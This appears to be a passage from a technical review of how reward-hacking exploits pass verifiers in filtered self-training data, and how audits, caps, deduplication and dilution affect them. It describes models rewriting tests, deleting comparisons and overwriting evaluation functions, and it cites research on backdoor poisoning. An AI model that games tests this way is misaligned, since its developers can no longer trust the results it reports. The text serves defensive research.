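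Commenters raised several other objections:

- Filtering might have removed the problems where hacking comes naturally, leaving those where the model tends to talk about hacking without doing it. The researchers replied that, with ten attempts, they could often keep an honest answer even to problems with high rates of hacking.
- The judge might have missed some hacks. The researchers had found and removed two or three such cases by hand, and had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
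- Developers already use a similar procedure to make a model behave as if it had been given a helpful prompt, so the direction of the effect isn't very surprising.
- The post says that honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. One commenter called this comparison misleading, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks.

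Nobody tested the explanation by training on the same answers without their reasoning, so it remains plausible but unproven. According to the post, this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack.

The finding still matters for audits because a reader who looked only at the final code would have approved all 146 samples. An auditor should also compare the prompt used for sampling with the one used for training. A mismatch is easy to introduce, and some methods, such as STaR with its hints, introduce one deliberately.

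It may help to sample answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train on them as if the prompt had permitted it. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, this prevented models from learning to write special cases to pass incorrect tests or to overwrite evaluation functions. Developers could try this in a filtered pipeline without changing its verifier or loss.

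### Estimating an exploit's probability in advance

An audit finds exploits only after they have entered the data. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate how likely an exploit is while it is still rare, using a statistical method called importance sampling:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits with the reasoning left out. When this copy then wrote its own reasoning, it often led to an exploit.
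2. They gave the first few words of that reasoning to the original model and let it continue.
3. They counted the exploits and multiplied each by the ratio p/q, where p is the original model's probability of writing that opening and q is the copy's.

For example, if the original model writes an opening once in 100,000 attempts and the copy writes it once in 100, the ratio is 0.001. If every opening had this ratio and 10% of the continuations were exploits, the estimated exploit rate would be one in 10,000.

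The researchers tested this on GPT-OSS-20b as it learned from examples of exploits, and compared the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a billion | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| 15 | 5 in 100 million | 4.5 in 1,000 |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates are far too low, and one of the later ones exceeds 100%, which is possible because the ratios are noisy. At the first checkpoint's measured rate, a developer who drew 64 answers to each of 1,000 prompts should expect about 19 exploits, but the estimate predicts almost none. The estimate therefore can't show that a round of sampling is safe.

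The method undercounts exploits because it looks for deliberate ones, and most early exploits seem accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 observed exploits had reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, this share had fallen to about 17%. An auditor who searches the reasoning for signs of intent will probably miss most of the early exploits, when removing them would help most. Such a search would also have flagged many of the honest answers in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, because they discussed the tests.

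The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Using only the first few checkpoints, EleutherAI ranked every type of exploit that later exceeded 10% above every type that didn't. This was an easy test, because eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that had never trained on exploits. Developers of a filtered pipeline could track these estimates from round to round and focus the audit on exploits whose estimates are rising, but this would not warn them of exploits that nobody had thought to include.

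Deng and colleagues predict when hacking will take over, which they define as the first training step at which at least half the sampled answers are hacks. Their simulator, SimHack, gives each prompt three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step, it draws answers from these probabilities and then adjusts the probabilities for all prompts, because learning to hack one problem can make hacking more likely on others. It estimates the size of these adjustments from a few real training runs.

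SimHack, a simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the results of eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its median error per set-up averaged 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for predictions based on five real runs of the same set-up. Its ranking of the set-ups had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking. Real runs that used problem orderings chosen with SimHack went almost twice as long, on average, before hacking took over.

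Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) also attributes reward hacking to both flaws in the reward and how training unfolds. In SimHack's experiments, the starting rate of hacking wasn't enough to predict when a model would reach the halfway point, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to get there. Models tended to reach it sooner when training drew more answers per prompt or put easy problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that late in an easy-first run, correct answers are too rare to compete with the hacks. A filtered dataset made up mostly of prompts like B has the same weakness.

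SimHack's predictions don't apply directly to filtered-sample training because its update rule imitates GRPO. A developer would have to write a different rule and fit it to several rounds of filtered training, but most pipelines run only a few rounds.

The preliminary sampling is useful even without the simulator. For one of their two loopholes, Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 answers per prompt before training. If an exploit appears in one of every 1,000 answers, that many samples would reveal it on about 64% of the prompts where it works, compared with 6% for 64 samples. A developer could sample this heavily on a subset of prompts and repair the verifier before building any training data, as with the audit for leaky tests. Any exploits found this way should stay out of the fine-tuning data, or the search will give the model more exploits to learn from.

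SimHack can also rank prompts by how strongly a hack on one encourages hacking on others, which is different from how often each prompt is hacked. In one environment, many wrong answers passed the visible examples through ordinary mistakes and far fewer hardcoded the expected outputs, yet hardcoding eventually dominated training. The highest-ranked prompt had an answer that returned memorised values for three inputs and zero for everything else. An auditor who can read only a few dozen samples could start with the accepted answers to highly ranked prompts.

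## Removing and capping near-duplicate successes

Many accepted answers repeat one another, so developers often thin them out before fine-tuning. They use three rules that are easy to confuse:

- A per-prompt cap keeps at most a fixed number of accepted answers to each prompt.
- Within-prompt deduplication keeps one copy of each distinct solution to a prompt.
- A template cap limits how often one pattern of answer can appear in the whole dataset, whatever the prompt.

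Per-prompt caps and within-prompt deduplication tend to raise a rare exploit's share of the data, because they mostly discard common, honest answers. A template cap limits an exploit only if the matching software detects the copies.

### Capping the answers to each prompt

Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 solutions per problem to make the data more varied and to reduce overfitting to easy problems, which would otherwise have supplied far more solutions than hard ones. Both reasons are sensible, but they depend on the accepted solutions being correct.

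A cap of 10 successes per prompt removes answers only from prompts with more than 10. In the running example, prompt A supplies about 32 honest answers for each exploit retained on prompt B. The cap reduces that ratio to 10:1, and keeping one answer per prompt reduces it to 1:1.

A random cap doesn't change an exploit's average share of the answers to prompt A. If one of 33 accepted answers is an exploit, a random cap of 10 keeps it about 30% of the time, and it then makes up 10% of that prompt's data, so its average share stays at 3%.

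A cap never adds exploits, but it can increase their share of the training data. If the developer makes a fixed number of passes over the data, the model trains on each retained exploit as often as it would have without the cap, but with fewer honest answers to offset it. If the developer trains for a fixed number of steps, the smaller dataset repeats more often, so the model trains on each retained exploit more often too.

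The benefit to accuracy is modest. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) tested a cap of 4 on two models that answer questions about images, with 8 and 16 samples per question. Over five rounds, the cap raised average accuracy by about a point in three of the four settings and lowered it by 1.7 points in the fourth. With one model and 16 samples, caps of 2, 4 and 8 gave 41.6%, 42.4% and 41.9%, compared with 41.4% without a cap. Guo and colleagues explain that a loose cap leaves the data unbalanced, while a tight one discards useful variety.

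### Keeping one copy of each distinct solution

Within-prompt deduplication can change an exploit's share much more than a cap of 10 does. The best-documented case is Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, an early paper on rejection sampling fine-tuning. Their procedure for grade-school word problems was:

1. Fine-tune a model on human solutions, then sample 100 solutions per question.
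2. Discard solutions with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation.
3. Extract the list of equations from each remaining solution and keep one solution for each distinct list.

The next table shows the average number of solutions per question for two of their models and what those averages imply for a solution that appeared only once.

| Model | Correct solutions | Distinct solutions | Share before deduplication | Share after deduplication |
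|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 53.3 | 5.25 | 2% | 19% |
| LLaMA 33B | 88.7 | 2.78 | 1% | 36% |

If a one-off solution is a false positive, deduplication multiplies its share of the question's data by about 10 for the smaller model and 32 for the larger one. Yuan and colleagues also kept a human solution for each question, which would reduce these shares somewhat. The larger model was right more often but more repetitive, which they attribute to overfitting on the training questions. Sampling it with more randomness produced 4.77 distinct solutions per question, so a one-off solution would still make up about 21% of its question's data.

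Drawing more samples doesn't solve this. Going from 50 to 100 samples raised the 7B model's distinct solutions only from 3.94 to 5.25, but it nearly doubles the chance of sampling an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 samples. The exploit's expected share after deduplication therefore rises by almost half, whereas it would stay the same without deduplication.

Yuan and colleagues adopted the rule because they wanted varied reasoning and found that the number of distinct solutions predicted accuracy better than the total number did. Deduplication cut the training set from about 400,000 examples to 47,000. Compared with training on the full set, it raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.2 points for three of four models and lowered it by 1.9 points for the other, so most of the repeats evidently added very little. But this comparison measured accuracy on ordinary questions, so it can't show how deduplication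 affects rare false positives.

Which copy is kept also matters. When two solutions had the same equations, Yuan and colleagues kept the one whose wording differed more from the other selected solutions. This rule favours unusual text, so a solution that reaches the right equations through an odd, invalid argument could displace thirty ordinary ones.

In *EvolveSearch*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule for an agent that answers questions by searching the web. For each question, they kept only the successful attempt with the most tool calls. They chose one attempt per question for diversity, and report that removing any of their three filtering rules hurt performance. Preferring long attempts would probably exclude a quick exploit on prompt A, where honest attempts take more steps, but it doesn't help on prompt B, where only the exploit succeeds.

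Deduplication helps against an exploit that is already common. Suppose a model exploits the verifier in 30 of 64 attempts and solves the problem honestly once. Exploits make up 97% of the accepted answers, but if all 30 count as copies of one solution, deduplication reduces their share to 50%. Because deduplication moves every distinct solution towards an equal share, it also increases the share of rare exploits.

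### Giving hard prompts more answers

Caps balance a dataset by removing answers to easy prompts. Several later methods instead add answers to hard prompts, which increases the number of exploits as well as their share of the dataset.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular mathematics dataset built by rejection sampling. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original collection but supplied only 10.5% of the sampled answers, and about half of these problems had no new answer. *DART-Math* offers two remedies. One samples each problem until 40 answers are correct. The other sets a target number of correct answers for each problem in proportion to how often the model fails it, up to 192 for the hardest.

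Tong and colleagues compared both with ordinary sampling, using about 590,000 examples each time. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model trained | Equal sampling | 40 correct answers per problem | More answers for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
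| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The gains are substantial for the two weaker models and about a point for the others. A separate model wrote all the answers, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers. Tong and colleagues note that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, but they don't address this problem.

Sampling until 40 answers pass would take about 80 draws on prompt A and 40,000 on prompt B, so a limit on draws is essential. Tong and colleagues found that 2,048 draws were enough for more than 90% of their problems. On prompt B, 2,048 draws would produce two exploits on average, with an 87% chance of at least one, compared with 6% for 64 draws.

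Guo and colleagues tried a simpler method called repeat-based padding, which copies the successful answers to each question until every solved question has the same number of examples. On one model with 16 samples, padding raised the hardest questions' share of the data from 1.5% to 6.6%. The method beat unmodified training in all four settings, by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

The following table applies these rules to the dataset from the audit example, which has 9,940 ordinary prompts and 1,000 prompts like B. The model solves the ordinary prompts half the time and can't exploit them. Figures are approximate averages, and every rule except the last uses 64 draws per prompt.

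| Rule | Honest answers | Exploits | Exploits' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything that passes | 318,000 | 64 | 0.02% |
| Keep at most 10 per prompt | 99,400 | 64 | 0.06% |
| Keep one per prompt | 9,940 | 62 | 0.62% |
| Copy answers until each solved prompt has 64 | 636,000 | 4,000 | 0.62% |
| Draw until 40 pass, with a limit of 2,048 draws | 398,000 | 2,050 | 0.51% |

Padding gives exploits the same share of the data as keeping one answer per prompt does, but the model trains on each exploit up to 64 times in every pass.

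Guided resampling, another of Guo and colleagues' methods, could be worse. It takes a successful answer to a hard question, cuts it off at various points and has the model continue from there. With one model and 16 samples, it had the highest average of the four main methods they compared, at 43.9%, compared with 41.4% for unmodified training. On prompt B, the only successful answer is the exploit, so some continuations would start with the test file already open, and the model could easily go on to delete the comparison.

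Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, provide direct evidence that favouring hard prompts lowers the quality of accepted answers. Ordinary sampling trained a model only once or twice on hard science questions over ten rounds, compared with 10 to 13 times on easy ones. When they prioritised questions the model had not attempted recently and seldom got right, false positives (correct answers with flawed reasoning) rose by 9% on average across four datasets, with GPT-4o judging 100 samples per method. These false positives are mostly honest mistakes, but the same priority rule would also favour exploits on hard prompts.

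As a remedy, *AdaSTaR* brings back easier questions while the model is weak. After each round, it moves only some of the attempted questions to the back of the queue, starting with those of highest priority. The fraction it moves is the square of the model's training accuracy. At 50% accuracy, a quarter of the questions move back and the others, which tend to be easier, soon come up again. The complete method had the best accuracy on all six benchmarks and used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate alternative. The easier questions dilute false positives but don't reduce the influence of any particular one.

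Guo and colleagues saw a related problem. By the fifth round, answers to the hardest questions had shrunk by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens, and were shorter than answers to the easiest ones. Some of the model's answers gave a conclusion with no reasoning. In another experiment, the model corrected its own failed answers, and removing those without reasoning raised average accuracy from 42.9% to 44.2%. Extra answers to hard questions are therefore worth checking more strictly.

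Developers may not need to favour the very hardest prompts. In *HS-STaR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) grouped problems by how often a model solved them in 100 attempts. Training only on problems solved less than 12.5% of the time was clearly worse than training on all problems, while training on those solved between 12.5% and 87.5% of the time was slightly better. They used a method that learns from pairs of right and wrong answers, so the result may not carry over to plain fine-tuning.

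The practical version of *HS-STaR* makes three attempts at each problem and uses the remaining samples on problems of moderate difficulty. It sets aside a problem if all three attempts fail and their reasoning also scores poorly. This would prevent heavy sampling of many prompts like B. But if one of the three attempts was an exploit, the prompt would look moderately difficult and receive extra samples.

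Adding new problems is another way to get variety. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100,000 examples from a wider range of problems, using ordinary rejection sampling. DeepSeekMath-7B averaged 50.2%, compared with 49.4% for the *DART-Math* version trained on nearly six times as many examples. Llama3-8B averaged 38.8%, about one percentage point below its *DART-Math* version. Different models wrote the answers in the two datasets, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that developers can get much of the benefit without sampling hard problems thousands of times.

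The main proposal in that paper, *TrajFusion*, is riskier with a weak verifier. It joins several wrong attempts and a correct one into a single training example, with a short prompt to reflect after each failure, and uses more wrong attempts when failures are frequent and varied. This raised the averages to 52.3% and 41.3%. On prompt B, the example would show honest attempts failing one after another until the exploit succeeds, which would teach the model to turn to exploits when honest attempts fail.

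### Capping one template across prompts

With a template cap, the developer groups all accepted answers by pattern, such as "opens the test file and deletes a comparison", and keeps at most a fixed number from each group, regardless of how many answers each prompt has. The cap removes only the surplus from large groups, whether those answers are honest or not, so answers with uncommon patterns all enter the data.

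A template cap limits an exploit that works on many prompts to a fixed number of examples. With one answer per prompt, the 1,000 prompts like B yield about 62 exploits, and a cap of 5 leaves 5 of them, reducing their share of the dataset from 0.62% to 0.05%. With 100,000 such prompts, the cap would still leave 5, instead of about 6,200. It also slows the growth of exploits between rounds. If the exploit rate on these prompts rises to 1% in the second round, the cap again leaves 5 exploits instead of 474.

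The rule targets the right exploits, because those accepted on many prompts tended to grow in the experiment by Li and colleagues. But it doesn't restore probability weighting. Each of the 5 remaining exploits still gets full weight in training, and the cap leaves 5 whether the model produces the exploit once in 1,000 samples or once in 100. Under a policy gradient, the expected push would be ten times as large in the second case. The cap also removes nothing when an exploit appears only four times, or when twelve different exploits appear five times each.

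It is hard to say how low the cap should be. McKee-Reid and colleagues made an exploit common by training on just 19 examples, with no honest answers mixed in. Five exploits among 10,000 honest answers should be much safer, but their experiment didn't test such a mix.

A low cap also discards many honest answers. Many real repairs follow the same pattern, such as adding a check for empty input. If 2,000 of the retained answers do this, a cap of 5 removes 1,995 of them. A cap of 100 would keep more honest answers, but it would also keep all 62 exploits.

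It is probably better to use the groups to guide an audit. Someone reads a few answers from each sizeable group, and the developer removes the bad groups entirely and leaves the legitimate ones unchanged. One careful reading could expose all 62 exploits. Groups that come mainly from prompts with low pass rates are the natural place to start.

### Recognising reworded exploits

Deduplication and template caps both depend on a test of whether two answers are the same. Developers can compare the answers' text, their structure or a numerical summary of their meaning, but each method can miss copies of an exploit.

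| Method | What counts as a match | How an exploit can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical text, perhaps after standardising spaces and names | The model comments out the comparison instead of deleting it |
| Structural | The same equations, program structure or sequence of actions | The model changes the expected value in the test instead of removing the comparison |
| Embedding-based | Similar numerical summaries produced by a language model | The surrounding code is about a different subject |

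Exact matching on whole answers is almost useless across prompts, because file names and function names differ even when the exploit is identical. Matching works better if the developer replaces those names with placeholders and compares only the edits to test files.

Structural matching ignores wording, so it catches more copies. Yuan and colleagues, for example, compare lists of equations, but they deliberately treat 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different so that the model learns that the order can change. A matcher equally strict about the order of an agent's actions would count trivial rearrangements of an exploit as separate solutions, so several versions could survive deduplication within one prompt. Matching equations across different problems would also require replacing the numbers with placeholders.

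Embedding-based matching converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats two answers as copies if their embeddings are close enough. It works best on reworded copies, but an embedding of a whole answer is likely to reflect its subject more than its method, so an exploit in a calendar program may be closer to an honest calendar repair than to the same exploit in a tax program. Embedding a short description of what the agent did, with the subject removed, should help. The developer also has to choose a threshold for closeness, and a looser one merges more honest answers that merely look alike.

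Missed copies weaken the guarantee of a template cap. If N copies of an exploit pass the verifier, the matcher recognises a share m of them, and the cap is c, the number that enter the data is

min(c, mN) + (1 − m)N.

With a cap of 5 and a matcher that recognises 90% of copies, about 11 of 62 exploit copies get through, and about 625 of 6,200. The total is no longer fixed, because the number of unrecognised copies grows with the dataset.

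Repeated rounds could make the matcher less effective. It misses 10% of the 62 exploits before the cap and more than half of the 11 that remain after it. A model trained on those 11 will probably use the missed forms more often in the next round, so the same matcher will recognise a smaller share of its exploits.

Matching answers by their effect would avoid most of these problems. A program that checks only whether an answer changed a test file catches that exploit however the model words it. But a developer who can describe an exploit that precisely should have the verifier reject it outright, since there is no reason to keep even five copies. Template caps are therefore most useful against repeated patterns that nobody has yet identified as exploits, but matching is also least reliable for those patterns.

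## Mixing in original data

Adding original data dilutes the exploits in a fine-tuning set. But it reduces the influence of every retained sample equally, regardless of how rarely the model produced that sample.

How much it helps depends on what the developer adds. Trusted solutions to the same prompts, such as ones that people wrote, give the model another answer to learn where it would otherwise see only the exploit. Unrelated examples, such as ordinary conversations, only make the exploits a smaller part of the whole. (Mixing in the base model's own samples works differently, as a form of KL anchor.)

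### Trusted solutions to the same prompts

If an exploit on prompt B enters the data alongside h trusted solutions to the same prompt, the cross-entropy loss for that prompt is the sum of −log π(y) over these 1 + h answers. Since probabilities can't sum to more than one, the loss is lowest when each answer, including the exploit, has probability 1/(1 + h).

| Trusted solutions to the prompt | Exploit's target share |
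|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The exploit's original probability doesn't appear in the formula. With nine trusted solutions, training pushes the exploit towards 10% whether the model originally produced it once in 100 samples or once in a million. Returning it to one in 1,000 would take 999 trusted solutions to that prompt. If the model already exploited the prompt half the time, the same nine solutions would lower the rate.

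Even one trusted solution per prompt helps. In the running example, 1,000 prompts like B yield about 62 exploits and no honest answers. Adding one trusted solution to each prompt makes the exploits 62 of 1,062 answers, or about 6% instead of 100%. The solutions to the 938 prompts that yielded no exploits probably help too, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts.

Developers disagree about whether to include human solutions. Yuan and colleagues keep one human solution per question. If a false positive appears once among a question's samples, the human solution lowers its share of that question's data from 19% to about 16% for their 7B model and from 36% to 26% for the 33B model. Singh and colleagues leave human solutions out of ReST-EM because such solutions may not be the best data to learn from and may be hard to obtain. Singh and colleagues also found that models improved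 more from their own solutions than from human ones. That is a good reason to train on samples, but it doesn't show that adding human solutions to the samples would do harm.

Cost is the bigger obstacle. Yuan and colleagues note that an educated person can solve hundreds of grade-school word problems a day. Human-written solutions are most needed for the software tasks that a model never solves, but those solutions are much more expensive.

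In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chat examples. Although half the data was harmless, the model gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of questions unrelated to medicine. Epifano then either deleted some of the bad advice or replaced it with correct answers to the same prompts, to test how much the correct answers help.

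| Change to the bad advice | A quarter changed | Half changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 26.8% misaligned | 26.3% misaligned |
| Replaced with correct answers | 19.5% misaligned | 14.1% misaligned |

The same bad answers remain in both rows, so the difference comes from the correct answers. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice and adding correct answers to other medical prompts gave 23.1%, about halfway between the two results. Correct answers to similar prompts are therefore a reasonable substitute when the developer has none for the exploited prompts.

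Epifano also tried this on a model trained to hack its rewards. The model's hacking score was 21 points lower after replacement than after deletion, just short of the 21.3 points Epifano had set in advance as the threshold for a clear result. The uncertainty range was wide (8 to 34 points), each condition had only three runs, and bad answers were far more common than exploits usually are in filtered data.

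### Unrelated original data

If exploits make up a share s of the retained samples, and original data make up a fraction m of the final mixture, the exploits' share of the mixture is s(1 − m). In the example from the audit section, 62 of the 10,000 retained samples are exploits, or 0.62%. Adding 10,000 original examples lowers this to 0.31%, and adding 90,000 lowers it to 0.06%. A developer should audit the retained samples before mixing them, since finding exploits at 0.06% takes ten times as many random readings as at 0.62%.

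All 62 exploits are still in the data, and with a fixed number of passes the model trains on each one as often as before. With a fixed number of steps, it trains on each exploit and each honest retained sample 1 − m times as often.

The unrelated data contain no competing answer to prompt B, so training still pushes the exploit's share of answers to that prompt toward 100%. Dilution slows this only if it reduces the number of times the model trains on the exploit.

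In the two-outcome model from earlier, cross-entropy training raises an exploit's probability from 0.1% to 50% about 128 times as fast as a policy gradient does. To cancel that difference by dilution, the mixture would have to be 99.2% original data. This would also slow learning from every honest retained sample by the same factor, whereas a policy gradient slows learning that much only for rare answers.

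### Exploits that survive dilution unnoticed

*Countdown-Code* shows that contamination with little effect at first can have a large effect later. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in two files. A model is supposed to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also rewrite the test or change the numbers or the target.

1. OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 16,000 attempts. It occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution.
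2. The researchers kept the 15,599 attempts that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 187, were exploits.
3. They fine-tuned several smaller models on the retained attempts for five passes.
4. They then trained the models with GRPO on new puzzles, rewarding any answer that passed the test.

After fine-tuning, the models almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, the hacking rate for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to peaks of 80% to 90%. Without the fine-tuning, neither model learned to hack. The rate stayed below 20% for Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and near zero for Llama3.1-8B.

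A policy gradient is slow to amplify an exploit mainly while the exploit is rare. If fine-tuning raises the exploit rate from 0.1% to 1%, it removes most of the delay, even though 1% still looks close to zero on a chart. A developer who tested Qwen2.5-7B straight after fine-tuning would therefore have concluded, probably wrongly, that the honest examples had suppressed the exploits.

The retained exploits also determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number.

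Removing the exploits worked much better than diluting them. When the researchers deleted every exploit before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and then ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any method they tried. Epifano's weak results for deletion are consistent with this, because Epifano left at least half of the bad advice in place.

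Deleting doubtful answers also does little harm when correct ones are plentiful. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) compared datasets of 944 sampled programs. Filling a quarter of the dataset with false positives lowered the score on new problems by 1.58 percentage points. Discarding three quarters of the correct answers to each problem, while keeping the dataset the same size, made no measurable difference. A developer who suspects some samples should therefore remove them before trying to dilute them with more data.

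In *Countdown-Code*, however, the models learned from attempts written by o4-mini rather than from their own samples, so the experiment doesn't show how training responds to an exploit that was rare for the model itself.

### The share of exploits or their number

Dilution can work only if the share of exploits matters, and not just how many there are. The evidence on this is mixed.

*Countdown-Code* suggests that the share of exploits in the training data affects later hacking. The researchers built datasets of 2,000 attempts in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits, fine-tuned three small models on each, and then applied reinforcement learning. All three models began hacking earlier when the share was higher. At 5%, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% hacking and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher shares. Llama3.2-3B reached about 80% at every share, but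 more slowly at 5%.

The researchers attribute these differences to the share of exploits, but the number also rose, from 100 to 200 to 400, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. Llama3.2-3B allows a better comparison because it was used in both experiments. Its hacking rate stayed below 20% with 187 exploits among 15,599 attempts, but reached about 80% with 100 among 2,000. The smaller dataset had fewer exploits yet led to much more hacking, which suggests that the honest attempts in the larger one protected the model. Some of that protection may have come from extra practice, since a model that can solve the puzzles has less need to cheat.

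*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety training. In datasets of 1,000 examples, small shares of these examples had small or unstable effects, and larger shares had stronger effects. Because the dataset size was fixed, the number of these examples again rose with their share.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays roughly constant as the amount of clean data grows. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest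 model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The same held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

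If a fixed number of exploits is enough to lock in the behavior, adding original data does not help, and the developer has to remove exploits or train on them fewer times. The risk would also increase as the dataset grows, because a verifier with a constant error rate would let through more exploits. If lock-in depends instead on the share of exploits in the data, a developer can offset each exploit with enough honest data.

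The two results probably differ because of what the clean data contained. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, no clean example showed the right response to a prompt with the trigger, so nothing counteracted the bad response. In *Countdown-Code*, thousands of clean examples showed honest solutions to the same kind of puzzle with the same editable test. This explanation is only an inference, because the models and the measures of success also differed.

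Mixing in clean data can strengthen a behaviour that is tied to a particular prompt. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the reward-hacking dialogues of Taylor and colleagues, with a system prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. In one condition, all 970 examples were reward-hacking dialogues. In another, 20% were, and the rest were the original model's answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. When tested under the grading-script prompt, the model trained only on hacks gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, about the same as before training, while the model trained on the diluted data gave them 15.7% of the time. Dilution made no difference under the normal prompt.

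Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. When every example contains both the task and the trigger, either could account for the bad behaviour, and training mostly links the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the task, so the model links the behaviour to the trigger instead. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

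In filtered samples, exploits and honest successes tend to come from different prompts. If honest samples come from easy prompts and exploits from hard ones, the model could learn to cheat when a problem looks hard. Nobody has tested whether difficulty can trigger cheating this way. If it can, adding more easy honest examples might make the cheating worse, and the developer would need trusted solutions to hard prompts.

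### Replacing or accumulating data over several rounds

A separate concern is model collapse, in which quality declines as each model trains on the previous model's output. Much of the case for keeping original data comes from research on model collapse, and that research began with unfiltered samples.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on children's stories, sampled a new set of stories from each model, and used the samples to train the next one. The error on real text rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier data, including the originals.

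In linear regression, if each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate instead, the error added in round i shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds are run.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is less optimistic, finding that some damage persists in a mixture unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the more optimistic result, which concerns whether errors keep growing, because *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with an equal amount of purely real data. *Position* (2025), a review of the debate, points out that errors don't keep growing when data accumulates, even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

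These results concern sampling noise and the gradual loss of variety, and they don't involve a verifier. A drawback of accumulation is that it also keeps any exploits retained in earlier rounds. Suppose the first round of the running example retains 62 exploits and the second retains 474, because the model now exploits the hard prompts 1% of the time. The developer also has 10,000 original examples.

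| Data used after the second round | Exploits | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Second-round samples only | 474 | 4.6% |
| Original data and second-round samples | 474 | 2.3% |
| Original data and samples from both rounds | 536 | 1.8% |

Accumulating everything gives the lowest share of exploits but the largest number. Keeping the original data and discarding old samples seems safer if the number matters. A developer who wants to keep the old samples should at least recheck them with the current verifier.

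### What the guarantees leave out

More recent theory includes a filter, making it closer to filtered-sample training. Wei, Xie and colleagues (*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, 2026) studied an image generator that trains on the images its users choose, while the images gradually change users' preferences. With no original data, whatever had an early advantage came to dominate. In one run, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When 90% of each training set came from original images, the ten categories stayed close to equal, regardless of users' initial preferences.

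Wei and colleagues prove that enough original data leads to a single stable outcome from any starting point. The proof's requirement is very conservative. With the experiment's settings, generated data would have to make up less than about one ten-billionth of the total, although 10% worked in practice. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to raters who disagree with one another.

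Stability is useful for preserving variety, but the stable outcome can include exploits. Applying the same kind of update to one prompt and a pass-or-fail verifier shows this. Let x be the share of the model's answers that are exploits, a the pass rate of its other answers, and η the share of generated data in training. The rest of the data are trusted solutions to the same prompt. If the verifier accepts every exploit, and the model fits the data fully, the next round's exploit rate is

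η x / (x + a(1 − x)).

This stops changing when x = (η − a)/(1 − a). If a is larger than η, the exploit dies out.

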